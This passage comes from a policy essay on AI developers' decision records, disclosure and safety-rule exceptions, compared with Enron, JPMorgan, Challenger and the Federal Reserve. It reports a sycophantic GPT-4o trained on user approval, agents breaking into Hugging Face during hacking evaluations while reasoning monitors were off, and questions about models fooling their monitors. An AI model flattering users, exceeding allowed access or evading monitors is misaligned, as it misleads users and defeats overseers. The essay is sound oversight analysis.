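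A record made before the launch would have exposed a gap in the evidence, because whoever filled in the entry for uncertainties would have had to write "we did not test for sycophancy" or leave an obvious omission. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the process either. So the good automated results showed very little about whether the model was sycophantic.

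It would also have shown how weak the reply to the testers was. People often like flattery, so users' approval could not show whether the model was flattering them. The training made this worse, because OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it uses the same kind of rating to judge A/B tests. It was therefore partly using users' approval to check a model it had trained to win that approval. This is much easier to notice when the objection and the reply are written side by side.

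OpenAI writes that "we" decided, but the account does not name who made the decision. It also does not give figures for the A/B test, the number of testers who had doubts, or any condition set in advance for withdrawing the update.

Press reports differ from OpenAI's account of what the testers said. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it because users came back more often. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, another summary of the investigation, also says that managers overruled the team, and that the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

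If the testers had only a vague sense that something was off, OpenAI made an understandable mistake with ambiguous evidence, but if they named the problem and managers preferred the usage figures, OpenAI knowingly accepted the risk. Outsiders cannot tell which happened. An auditor could quickly find out from a record, filed before 24 April, of the testers' words and the decision-maker's reply.

OpenAI reversed the decision quickly. It watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving properly. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Delaying the Sunday fix to write a full record would have been silly. In an emergency, a short note of who decided and why is enough, and staff can complete the record the next day.

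Even a good record might not have stopped the launch. Testers probably feel that something is slightly off before many launches that turn out fine, and a manager could have written "minor concerns about tone, users like it" and gone ahead. But after twenty such records, OpenAI would know how often its testers' vague doubts had been right and could weigh them accordingly.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to block launches over problems such as deception or personality even when the A/B results were good. Explicit approval is fairly close to a decision record, but OpenAI did not say it would publish who gave the approval or what the testers thought.

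### Dividing the record among its readers

Different readers need different parts of the record. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give an independent supervisor the full record and tell the public only that it exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. Charnock and colleagues would also give regulators and trusted outsiders more information than the public, but they leave the exact division to future work.

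The table shows one possible way to divide the GPT-4o record. Where OpenAI's account has no information, the entry describes what the company would have had to write.

| | Public | Auditors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Whether to launch despite testers' doubts | The same, with earlier drafts | The same |
| **Evidence** | Types of test and general results | Full scores, A/B figures and design, weights of the training signals | Main results, and the auditors' view of them |
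| **Uncertainties** | No launch test for sycophancy | Related research that had not reached the launch process | Which users a sycophantic model could harm, and how |
| **Objections and replies** | The substance of both, without testers' names | Original notes, and interviews with the testers | The substance of both, and any dispute about what testers said |
| **Decider** | Name and position | The same, with everyone who advised | Name and position |
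| **Reversal** | What would trigger a rollback, and how long it takes | Monitoring data | Triggers, number of users affected, reports of harm |
| **Review date** | The date, and later the outcome | Full review | Full review, if harm occurred |

Auditors need the most material because they have to check whether the record is true and complete. A regulator has to judge whether the company met its legal duties, and usually oversees several companies. It can often start with the auditors' findings and ask for the original documents if something looks wrong. It would seldom need the exact weights of the training signals.

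The public version here contains more than Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. ChatGPT's users would have learned very little from reading only that someone had challenged the decision. They needed to know that the testers were concerned about how the model talked to people, because knowing this might have affected whether they took its advice. But OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information.

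### Reasons for keeping things back

Charnock and colleagues propose a table of questions for developers to answer about the models they use internally, covering the models' capabilities, what staff use them for, the safeguards, and how the company governs their use. A developer would say, for example, how long its models work without human steering, whether it has tested their ability to fool their monitors, and roughly how many employees have access. It would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly.

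They would start with four questions that they think offer large benefits with few drawbacks. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them? How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models? Which safeguards does it have in place? What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

Developers already publish some of this. Anthropic disclosed that it stress-tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before deploying it widely inside the company, and that the model had made its staff about four times as productive on average. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. But these reports follow no standard procedure, so each company chooses what to cover and in how much detail. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a report is hard to verify without access to the models,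 so a more detailed report is not necessarily more accurate.

Their table covers only internal use, but the reasons for withholding answers also apply to releases. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold some details, such as the weight of each signal used to train GPT-4o, but not the testers' doubts, which would hardly help a competitor build a better chatbot. OpenAI described the new training signal in general terms a week after the launch, so it evidently thought that much was safe to reveal. Similarly, a company worried about revealing its research plans could report how fast its computing power had grown without giving the total.

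The risk that disclosure will help attackers depends on what the company discloses. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between methods that shape a model's behaviour, such as training it on written principles, and safeguards that catch particular violations. An exact description of a misuse filter might reveal a specific weakness, which a description of the training methods generally would not.

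That justifies keeping the filter's details from the public, but keeping them from everyone could make the filter less secure, because skilled outsiders may need them to find its faults. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers also found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI after the companies gave them access to non-public versions, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

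Disclosure can also put pressure on rivals, for example when a company reveals that it is devoting more computing power to internal research, and this problem is harder to deal with. Regulators still have good reason to want such figures, which can indicate how quickly AI is taking over AI research, so companies should report them to regulators privately. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a company might use a competitor's weak governance to excuse its own. Secrecy would remove that excuse, but it would also prevent customers, investors and regulators from objecting to the weak governance.

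Embarrassment is the worst of the four reasons, and a company can easily present it as one of the others. A more serious version of the argument is METR's concern, cited by Charnock and colleagues, that developers who have to publish whatever they find may avoid looking too closely. Confidentiality can also make companies more willing to let outsiders look. It seems right for a review meant to find faults, but that would be a bad reason to keep the faults secret forever. In the GPT-4o case, a note at launch that some testers found the model's tone odd might have embarrassed OpenAI much less than admitting it after the rollback.

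### Delay, redaction and summary

A company that has a good reason to withhold something can publish it later, redact it or describe it in general terms. Delay works for information that soon stops being sensitive, such as the start of a new model's training, but it works badly for warnings. Users had the faulty GPT-4o for only a few days, so the testers' doubts would have been useless to those users if published even a week late.

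Redaction is better suited to hiding a specific weakness in a safeguard. It leaves the surrounding text in place, so readers can see that something is missing and ask about it. They cannot judge whether the company had a good reason for removing it, so an outsider should check the blacked-out text. Long redacted documents are also tiresome, so few people will read hundreds of pages of them.

Summaries are the most readable and the easiest to abuse, because readers cannot see what the writer left out. For example, OpenAI published two explanations of the GPT-4o episode a few days apart. In the first and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This was true, as far as anyone can tell, but the explanation did not mention that testers had raised doubts before the launch, which is probably the most important fact for judging the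 decision. Someone who read only this explanation would have thought that OpenAI had made a technical mistake without any warning.

For most decisions, the company should publish a summary that an auditor has checked against the full record. It should publish redacted documents only when their exact wording matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the company should give a reason and a time limit for anything it withholds, and should never conceal that the record exists. A company can still give a bad reason or set too long a limit, but outsiders then have something specific to dispute.

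### How publicity changes a discussion

People may speak differently if they know that others will read what they said. The US Federal Reserve accidentally created a good test of this. Its rate-setting committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, consists of seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along.

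The Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He thought members needed to try out half-formed ideas and change their minds. But under political pressure the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and it soon extended the policy to future meetings. Members at the earlier meetings had thought their words would stay private, but from then on they expected publication.

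In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared the two periods using 149 meetings from 1987 to 2006. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used an algorithm to sort the vocabulary into 40 topics by which words tended to occur together. The topics let them measure how widely each member's remarks ranged and how closely they matched the rest of the committee's.

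After the change in October 1993, the meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more focused on numbers. Hansen and colleagues describe these shifts as large, but the economy was also changing, which could have affected what members discussed. They therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Both groups faced the same economy, but publicity should affect newer members more because their reputations are less settled. If newer members changed more after that date, publicity is a likely cause.

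The newer members did change more, in two ways. In the first part of each meeting, members present views of the economy that they have spent weeks preparing. In these presentations, the newer members increased their use of numbers and their range of topics relative to their experienced colleagues. Hansen and colleagues call this effect discipline, meaning that people prepare better when outsiders will eventually judge their work.

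In the second part, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. Here, the newer members spoke less often, kept to a narrower range of topics and used less dissenting language. This conformity is roughly what Greenspan had feared. An earlier study by Meade and Stasavage also found that members disagreed with the chairman less often once they expected publication.

To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured influence, meaning how far other members took up the topics a member raised. Newer members became more influential after the change, particularly with Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline was at least as important as conformity. That is encouraging, but more influence in a discussion does not necessarily improve the decision. A well-prepared newcomer could get colleagues talking about a topic and still not admit to thinking the chairman was wrong.

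The committee's governors also almost stopped dissenting in formal votes. According to figures published by the Cato Institute, they cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of those from 1994 onwards. The regional presidents cast 241 over the whole period, including 72 from 1994 onwards, so their rate fell from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. Publication of the transcripts cannot fully explain the change among governors, since it applied equally to the presidents, who kept dissenting.

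For an AI developer, these findings favour publishing the prepared parts of a decision and keeping the discussion private. Staff who know that others will read their evidence have a reason to prepare it well. They also need to be able to raise a half-formed worry, such as a feeling that a model is slightly off, without having it published under their name. Rosenbacke and colleagues would withhold objectors' names from the public so that junior staff can object safely. The Federal Reserve results support this, because the newer members were the ones who became more cautious.

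The pressure to conform could be stronger at an AI company than at the Federal Reserve. Federal Reserve governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and the public reads their words only after five years. An engineer at an AI company may have much less job security, and would see a summary published within weeks. But a decision record contains far less than a transcript, and an engineer who objects has less to fear from it if their name is protected.

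Publicity can also move the real discussion into private conversations. Greenspan used to visit the other governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. To check whether such conversations could explain their results, Hansen and colleagues looked only at the regional presidents, who were less likely to take part in them, and the results became stronger. But staff at an AI company could easily agree on a launch in private messages and then fill in the record as a formality. An auditor who suspects this should compare the record's date with the dates of the messages, and check whether anyone announced the launch internally before anyone replied to the objections.

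## Granting exceptions without hiding them

An exception needs a decision record like any other decision, but someone also needs to count the exceptions. A rule usually stops restraining people because managers grant one sensible-looking exception after another, not because the company decides to abandon it. Without a count, people won't notice this happening.

Forbidding all exceptions doesn't work well either. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to a capability could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and notes that Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls. Still, people who cannot get an exception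 have a reason to decide that the rule never applied to them, and that decision is harder for outsiders to see than an exception.

### Exceptions at AI developers

Some exceptions give trusted users weaker safeguards. OpenAI began one such programme in February 2026 and announced it in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). A model that refuses to look for security flaws is of little use to the people who repair them, so OpenAI's classifiers, which judge whether a request is dangerous, block fewer requests from vetted defenders. These defenders can use the models to find vulnerabilities and analyse malware. OpenAI still blocks credential theft, the deployment of malware and attacks on other people's systems.

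In April, OpenAI added more levels of access and offered users at the highest level GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to be more capable at security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, approved organisations may not extend access to their own customers. Applicants to a related programme for businesses must supply extra identification and describe their professional use. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that these checks will not prevent all misuse.

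OpenAI disclosed this exception fairly well, since the public knows who can apply, what they gain and what stays blocked. But the number of users it gave is only a planned figure. To judge the vetting, an outsider would need to know how many applicants OpenAI accepted, how many it rejected and how many it later expelled.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (March 2026) states that the company may adapt its restrictions to a government agency's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. For example, it may let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. The bans on weapons design, censorship, domestic surveillance, disinformation and malicious hacking remain. The exceptions apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier of protection than Anthropic uses for its most capable models.

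Anthropic publishes its criteria for granting exceptions to government agencies, which include how much independent and democratic oversight an agency is under. It does not name the agencies or give their number in that document, so readers can judge the policy but not how generously Anthropic applies it. Some agencies may have good reasons to keep a contract secret, but these reasons seldom apply to the total number of agencies.

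A developer can also skip a test. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 with a system card for Thinking only. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, found no public safety tests of Pro. Readers then pointed out that Pro was probably the same model making several attempts at a problem in parallel, and that OpenAI had treated such versions this way since at least o3-pro. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post, and they think it highly unlikely that Pro poses a catastrophic risk.

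OpenAI handled the same exception better in 2025. In the GPT-5 system card, quoted in a comment under the post, OpenAI disclosed that it had not rerun its safety tests on the Pro version because the results for the ordinary version were "strong proxies". It did run the biology tests on Pro, because GPT-5 was close to the "High" threshold in biology, where extra attempts might matter. Readers of the card can see what OpenAI left out, why, and where that reason stopped applying. For GPT-5.4 Pro, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI skipped the tests or ran them privately.

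Google gave a similar reason in February 2026, when it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out additional evaluations. Google made both statements, which may be true, only because it was asked.

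Sometimes a test stops being useful and the company substitutes weaker evidence. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR could examine the survey because Anthropic was open about relying on it.

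Leaving a safeguard or monitor off during internal work is the hardest exception to see from outside. In May 2025, Anthropic began using classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers for training. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report in August 2026, fifteen months after the gap began. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another item from that document, an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

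Two safeguards were missing from the same OpenAI hacking tests for different reasons. OpenAI deliberately turned off the classifiers that block hacking requests, because it could not measure what a model is able to do if the model kept being blocked. It relied on an isolated environment to contain the model. OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these "did not run on the evaluations" from which agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had never extended the monitors to those tests, and it has not named anyone who decided to leave them out.

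A gap of this kind is in one respect worse than an exception, because nobody has to ask for it. Someone who asks for an exception has to admit that a rule exists and explain why it should not apply. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring covers all frontier runs of both kinds. It takes a lot of computing power, so research teams that are short of computing power will have a good reason to ask for exceptions.

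### How exceptions failed elsewhere

Older institutions have left much better records of exceptions that went wrong, mostly because investigators could demand the documents afterwards.

In 1999 Andrew Fastow, the finance chief of the American energy company Enron, proposed to run private partnerships that would do business with Enron. The company's code of conduct forbade officers to profit from such a business unless the chairman and chief executive determined that this would not harm Enron. Top management made that determination, and the board approved it. A committee of directors led by William Powers examined the results in the 2002 Powers Report.

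The board's conditions were that Enron's chief accounting officer and chief risk officer review each deal, and that board committees examine the deals once a year. The Powers committee found that the directors' reviews were too brief. It also found that Jeffrey Skilling, a senior executive, took almost no part in overseeing the deals, although Fastow had told directors that Skilling had substantial duties. Fastow made at least 30 million dollars from the partnerships. Their deals helped Enron overstate its earnings by almost a billion dollars between the third quarters of 2000 and 2001, and Enron collapsed in December 2001.

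Enron's directors knew about the exception from the beginning, but its conditions failed. Fastow's own colleagues had to enforce them, and the directors did not find out in time how much money he was making. Shareholders could find mentions of the partnerships in Enron's filings, but the Powers committee thought these were too obscure to convey what was going on.

Managers at JPMorgan Chase treated risk limits as negotiable. In early 2012, a London unit that was supposed to invest the bank's spare deposits built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. Other traders called the man who placed them the "London Whale". A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the unit had breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012.

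One of these limits applied to value-at-risk, an estimate of how much the bank might lose on a bad day. When the positions pushed the whole bank over its limit in January, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase. Days later the unit adopted a new value-at-risk model that it had developed itself. The unit's value-at-risk fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, although the positions had not become safer. The bank's reviewers had approved the model despite known problems, and the bank withdrew it in May.

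The bank's risk managers and its federal regulator both received reports of the breaches, but the regulator failed to ask about them. By another measure, the positions could lose 6.3 billion dollars in a year, but one of the unit's risk managers dismissed the number as "garbage". The unit lost at least 6.2 billion. After 330 breaches, a manager learns very little from another one, especially if nothing happened after the earlier ones.

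The cryptocurrency exchange FTX is a simpler case because the exception had no respectable purpose. FTX automatically closed a customer's positions when the collateral behind them fell too low, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, promoted this as a strength of the exchange. In December 2022 complaints, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission alleged that FTX exempted Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried also owned, from these automatic closures and gave it an almost unlimited line of credit.

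A few executives knew about Alameda's exemption, including those who wrote it into FTX's software. Customers and investors did not, and FTX had told investors that Alameda had no special privileges. Regulators put the loss at over $8 billion in customer deposits. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. A written procedure would not have restrained people willing to lie about it, but an outside engineer with access to the code could have found the exemption.

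NASA's exception is the most instructive for an AI developer because the people who granted it were neither stealing nor trying to mislead anyone. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. In 1985 engineers found that one of these seals had failed in flight, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a launch constraint, which meant the shuttle could not fly until NASA resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint. Mulloy waived it for each of the next six flights. On the seventh, in January 1986, a seal in a different joint failed and Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

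The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or the six waivers. NASA had no system that required all levels of management to consider them. The Commission concluded that NASA appeared to have waived constraints at the expense of safety.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed part of this account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the waivers were a routine, documented procedure, and that the engineers who accepted damage to the seals were following NASA's rules. Each time the shuttle came back safely with a damaged seal, they analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and that judgement became the standard for the next flight. She called this the normalization of deviance. NASA headquarters had also received a briefing on the seals in August 1985, so nobody was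 hiding the general problem.

If Vaughan is right, a waiver procedure can produce the drift it is supposed to prevent. Each of Mulloy's waivers applied to one flight and came with a reason, and every safe landing seemed to confirm the reason. No rule required the sixth waiver to be harder to get than the first.

The closest case in the technology industry is Meta's "cross-check" programme, which gave certain Facebook and Instagram users extra protection from mistaken moderation. If Meta's systems flagged an ordinary user's post as breaking the rules, the company usually removed it at once. A flagged post by a politician, celebrity or business partner on the list stayed up until more people had reviewed it. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the scale of the programme in 2021.

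In December 2022 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation, published its findings on cross-check, Meta's programme for giving certain users' posts extra review before removing them. Meta took more than five days on average to decide on these posts, and people could still see and share them in the meantime. The Board accepted that important speech might deserve a second look, but it found the programme better suited to satisfying business concerns than to protecting human rights. Meta had also not tracked whether the extra reviews led to more accurate decisions.

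This case resembles trusted access to AI models more than the others do. In both, an automatic filter sometimes blocks people doing something valuable, and the company is tempted to favour its biggest customers. The Board recommended that Meta separate users who needed protection for the sake of public debate from those it protected for commercial reasons, publish its criteria, and label certain protected accounts. Meta adopted many of the recommendations but declined to label the accounts. An AI developer could at least record how many of its trusted users are major customers.

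### Disclosing waivers after Enron

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 406 requires a listed company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers, and to explain why if it has none. The company must also promptly disclose any change to the code and any waiver for those officers. The SEC extended these duties to cover the chief executive.

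Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, the form American companies use to report important events between their regular filings, requires the company to describe the waiver, name the officer who received it and give the date, all within four business days. The company may publish this on its website instead if it has told investors in advance that it will.

The SEC also requires companies to disclose "implicit waivers", which occur when an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code and the company does not act within a reasonable time. AI developers could adopt a similar rule. A manager who learned that a monitor was not running would then have to restore it, request an exception or report the lapse as an implicit exception.

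The law has a serious weakness because the company writes the code. The SEC defines a waiver as the company's approval of a material departure from the code, so a company whose code allows conflicts of interest with a committee's approval can approve them without a waiver. Enron's code, for example, allowed Fastow's partnerships if management determined that they would do no harm, and management made that determination. A company with the same code today could argue that it had followed its rules and had no waiver to report.

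*Placebo Ethics* (Usha Rodrigues and Mike Stegemoller, 2010) found that companies very rarely reported waivers under the provision, even though their annual filings disclosed officers' dealings of the kind that had worried Congress. Investors still got the information, but often months later and without any sign that the company had made an exception to its rules.

Rewriting the code is somewhat more visible, since the company must disclose substantive amendments within the same four days. But readers of the amendment may not learn which officer needed it. They see even less when the company reinterprets the existing text instead.

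### Changing the meaning of a rule

OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a developer can interpret a rule instead of granting an exception to it. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level, and announced that it was "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also calls for safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had omitted these safeguards and therefore broken its own framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow.

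OpenAI disputed this. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had clarified it in the system card. In its view, the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and its experts' opinions that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

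OpenAI's reading may be what the people who wrote the framework intended. OpenAI's case is weakest on timing, because it published the clarification together with the model that benefited from it. An exception would have applied only to that model and could have had an end date, whereas the interpretation also applies to every later model. The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release therefore seems fair whichever reading is correct.

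xAI narrowed a rule in a similar way. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher recounts that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. If xAI had a good argument for excluding coding models, it could have written the exclusion into the framework a week earlier.

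Companies need to amend their rules, and frequent amendments are not necessarily a sign of bad faith. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 3.0, which took effect in late February 2026, to version 3.4 by 8 July. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as one in April that strengthened external review. Anthropic publishes a dated log of the changes with short explanations, which lets readers compare versions. A better log would also state which current or planned model each change affects, and whether that model would have complied with the old text.

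### A procedure for exceptions

These cases suggest that an exception should start with a written request, and that the person who grants it should not profit from it or report to someone who does. Mulloy was responsible for the booster project as well as for the waivers, and Fastow's deals went to his fellow executives for review. For a minor rule, a manager from another team is probably independent enough. An exception to a rule about catastrophic risks should need approval from someone outside the research and product teams.

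A request for an exception has to state which harm the rule prevents and what will prevent it while the exception lasts. A team that writes only "The monitor slows down our experiment" has explained why it wants the exception but has not addressed safety. OpenAI gave a much better reason for switching off classifiers in its hacking tests, because it named a substitute, the isolated environment. The person deciding should then ask what would happen if the substitute failed, and whether anyone would notice.

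An exception's scope should be as narrow as the reason for it allows, and should specify the model, the people, the systems and the amount of use. These details are needed because exceptions vary enormously in size, yet a register would count one engineer working unmonitored for an afternoon and a platform with 50,000 contractors as one entry each.

Every exception needs an expiry date, after which the rule applies again unless somebody acts. Expiry alone is too weak, since each shuttle waiver covered only a single flight but waivers were granted again for later flights. Each renewal should therefore be harder to get than the last. The original grantor could decide on the first renewal after seeing new evidence, and someone more senior could decide on the second. After that, the company should either end the exception or openly amend the rule, because a permanent exception changes the rule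 in practice.

Someone must also compare the register of exceptions with what is actually running across the whole company. If 100 training runs require monitoring and the monitoring system covers 88 of them, the register should contain exceptions for the other 12. If it contains only seven, five runs are unmonitored without permission. This check could have found the gaps at Anthropic and OpenAI, where a register of requests might have been empty.

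The company can publish the number of exceptions to each rule every quarter, and separately report any exception to a rule about catastrophic risk within a few days. It can share customers' names and the details of disabled safeguards only with auditors. New interpretations of rules belong in the same register as exceptions, with the name of the first model or customer to benefit. This closes part of the loophole in Section 406, though the company still decides what counts as a new interpretation.

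If the procedure were slow, busy staff would stop asking for exceptions, which would defeat its purpose. Small requests should take a few minutes to write and get an answer within a day. In an emergency, one responsible person could grant an exception immediately, provided it lapses after perhaps three days and someone else reviews it.

### A quarter of exceptions

Suppose a developer starts a quarter with 10 exceptions in force, each lasting a month unless someone renews it. The figures below are invented.

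| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New requests** | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| **New exceptions granted** | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| **Exceptions due to expire** | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| **Renewals requested** | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| **Renewals granted** | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| **In force at the end of the month** | 16 | 20 | 25 |
| **Share of computing time without required monitoring** | 4% | 8% | 15% |

The number of exceptions in force has risen from 10 to 25. But the company could truthfully announce that requests had fallen by a fifth, that it had refused about 40% of them, and that it was granting fewer new exceptions every month. A reader of that announcement would think the rules were getting stronger.

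The renewals explain the difference. Staff renewed 40% of the expiring exceptions in the first month, 56% in the second and 75% in the third. The company examined new requests critically but approved all 28 renewals, so renewal had become a formality. The same thing happened with the shuttle waivers, where the reason to continue was that nothing had gone wrong.

The ages of the exceptions are also useful. If the same four exceptions were renewed in all three months and five others in the last two, nine of the 25 have been renewed at least twice. A limit of two renewals would have forced the company to end the oldest four exceptions by the third month, either by restoring the rule or by changing it.

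The 25 exceptions might be no worse than the earlier 10 if the company now has two and a half times as many projects. The last row accounts for such growth by showing how much work is exempt from the rule, as a share of all the work the rule covers. That share has almost quadrupled since the first month, which could be due to a single large exception that hardly affects the count.

The company should decide in advance which figures will trigger a review. It might review a rule when staff renew more than half of the expiring exceptions, or when the number in force rises for two months in a row. In this example, both would happen at the end of the second month, when 8% of the computing time was unmonitored. If the review finds that the rule is badly written, the company should amend it.

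If the company redefines "frontier model" at the start of the next quarter so that eight of the exceptions are no longer needed, the number in force drops from 25 to 17 and the official share of unmonitored work falls, even though the same models still run without monitors. JPMorgan's new risk model halved its reported risk in much the same way. To keep the figures from misleading readers, the company would have to publish them under both the old and new definitions for at least a year.

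## Giving someone inside the power to refuse

A limit on renewals is useful only if someone can issue a binding refusal of the next request. That person needs stop authority, the power to prevent or halt an action rather than just advise against it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group doesn't have this power. Risk officers, board committees and trustees sometimes do, at least on paper, but they have often found it hard to use.

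To use the power to refuse, people inside the company need information from more than just those they might refuse, since a manager who wants a launch is unlikely to volunteer the best argument against it. Their pay, promotion and outside business should not depend on their answer. They need enough time to study the evidence before the deadline, and staff who can rerun a test or tell when a result looks wrong. They also need protection from dismissal, because a company can otherwise undo a refusal by replacing whoever made it.

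It also matters what happens if the overseer does nothing. An overseer who is busy or confused delays a launch that requires their approval, but lets through one that goes ahead unless they object.

### Risk officers at two banks

In the early 2000s Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, one of Britain's biggest mortgage lenders. He warned the board that the bank's sales culture had outgrown its controls. The chief executive, James Crosby, later removed him. Moore told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that his successor came from the sales side and had never been a risk manager. Crosby denied removing Moore because of the warnings, and KPMG, which HBOS hired to investigate, supported the bank. But not everyone accepted KPMG's finding, because the firm was also HBOS's auditor.

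HBOS ran short of funding in 2008 and survived only through a takeover and public money. Keeping Moore might not have prevented this, since his warnings were mostly about sales to ordinary customers and the largest losses came from loans to companies. But in *An Accident Waiting to Happen* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found a wider problem. HBOS's group risk directors had little experience of risk work, had less power than the lending divisions, and knew that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank, so they had reason to go along with the divisions even if nobody threatened them.

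Staff at Credit Suisse saw the danger and had the power to act, but they let it grow. Archegos Capital Management was a private investment firm that made huge bets on a few shares through contracts with banks. Credit Suisse held too little collateral from Archegos, and the amount did not rise automatically as the bets became riskier. In 2020 the bank's estimate of its potential loss on Archegos exceeded ten times the limit. An oversight committee discussed Archegos in September 2020 and did not return to it for about six months, according to the July 2021 report by Paul, Weiss, the law firm the bank's board hired to investigate.

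In February 2021 Credit Suisse proposed stricter terms, but Archegos kept putting off discussing them. The bank continued to pay out Archegos's gains. Between 11 and 19 March it paid Archegos 2.4 billion dollars, most of which it could have kept under the stricter terms. Archegos defaulted a week later. Credit Suisse lost about 5.5 billion dollars on a client that had brought in less than 20 million in 2020.

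Paul, Weiss found no fraud and concluded that the bank's systems had identified the risk. The bank may have failed to act partly because the head of the business unit's own risk team had come from sales and had previously looked after the Archegos account. Another possible reason is that exceeding the limit had no automatic effect, so somebody had to choose to confront a client, and on any given day it was easier to wait. If the limit had blocked new trades until a named person approved them, the block would have restrained Archegos while staff hesitated.

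### Do stronger risk officers reduce losses?

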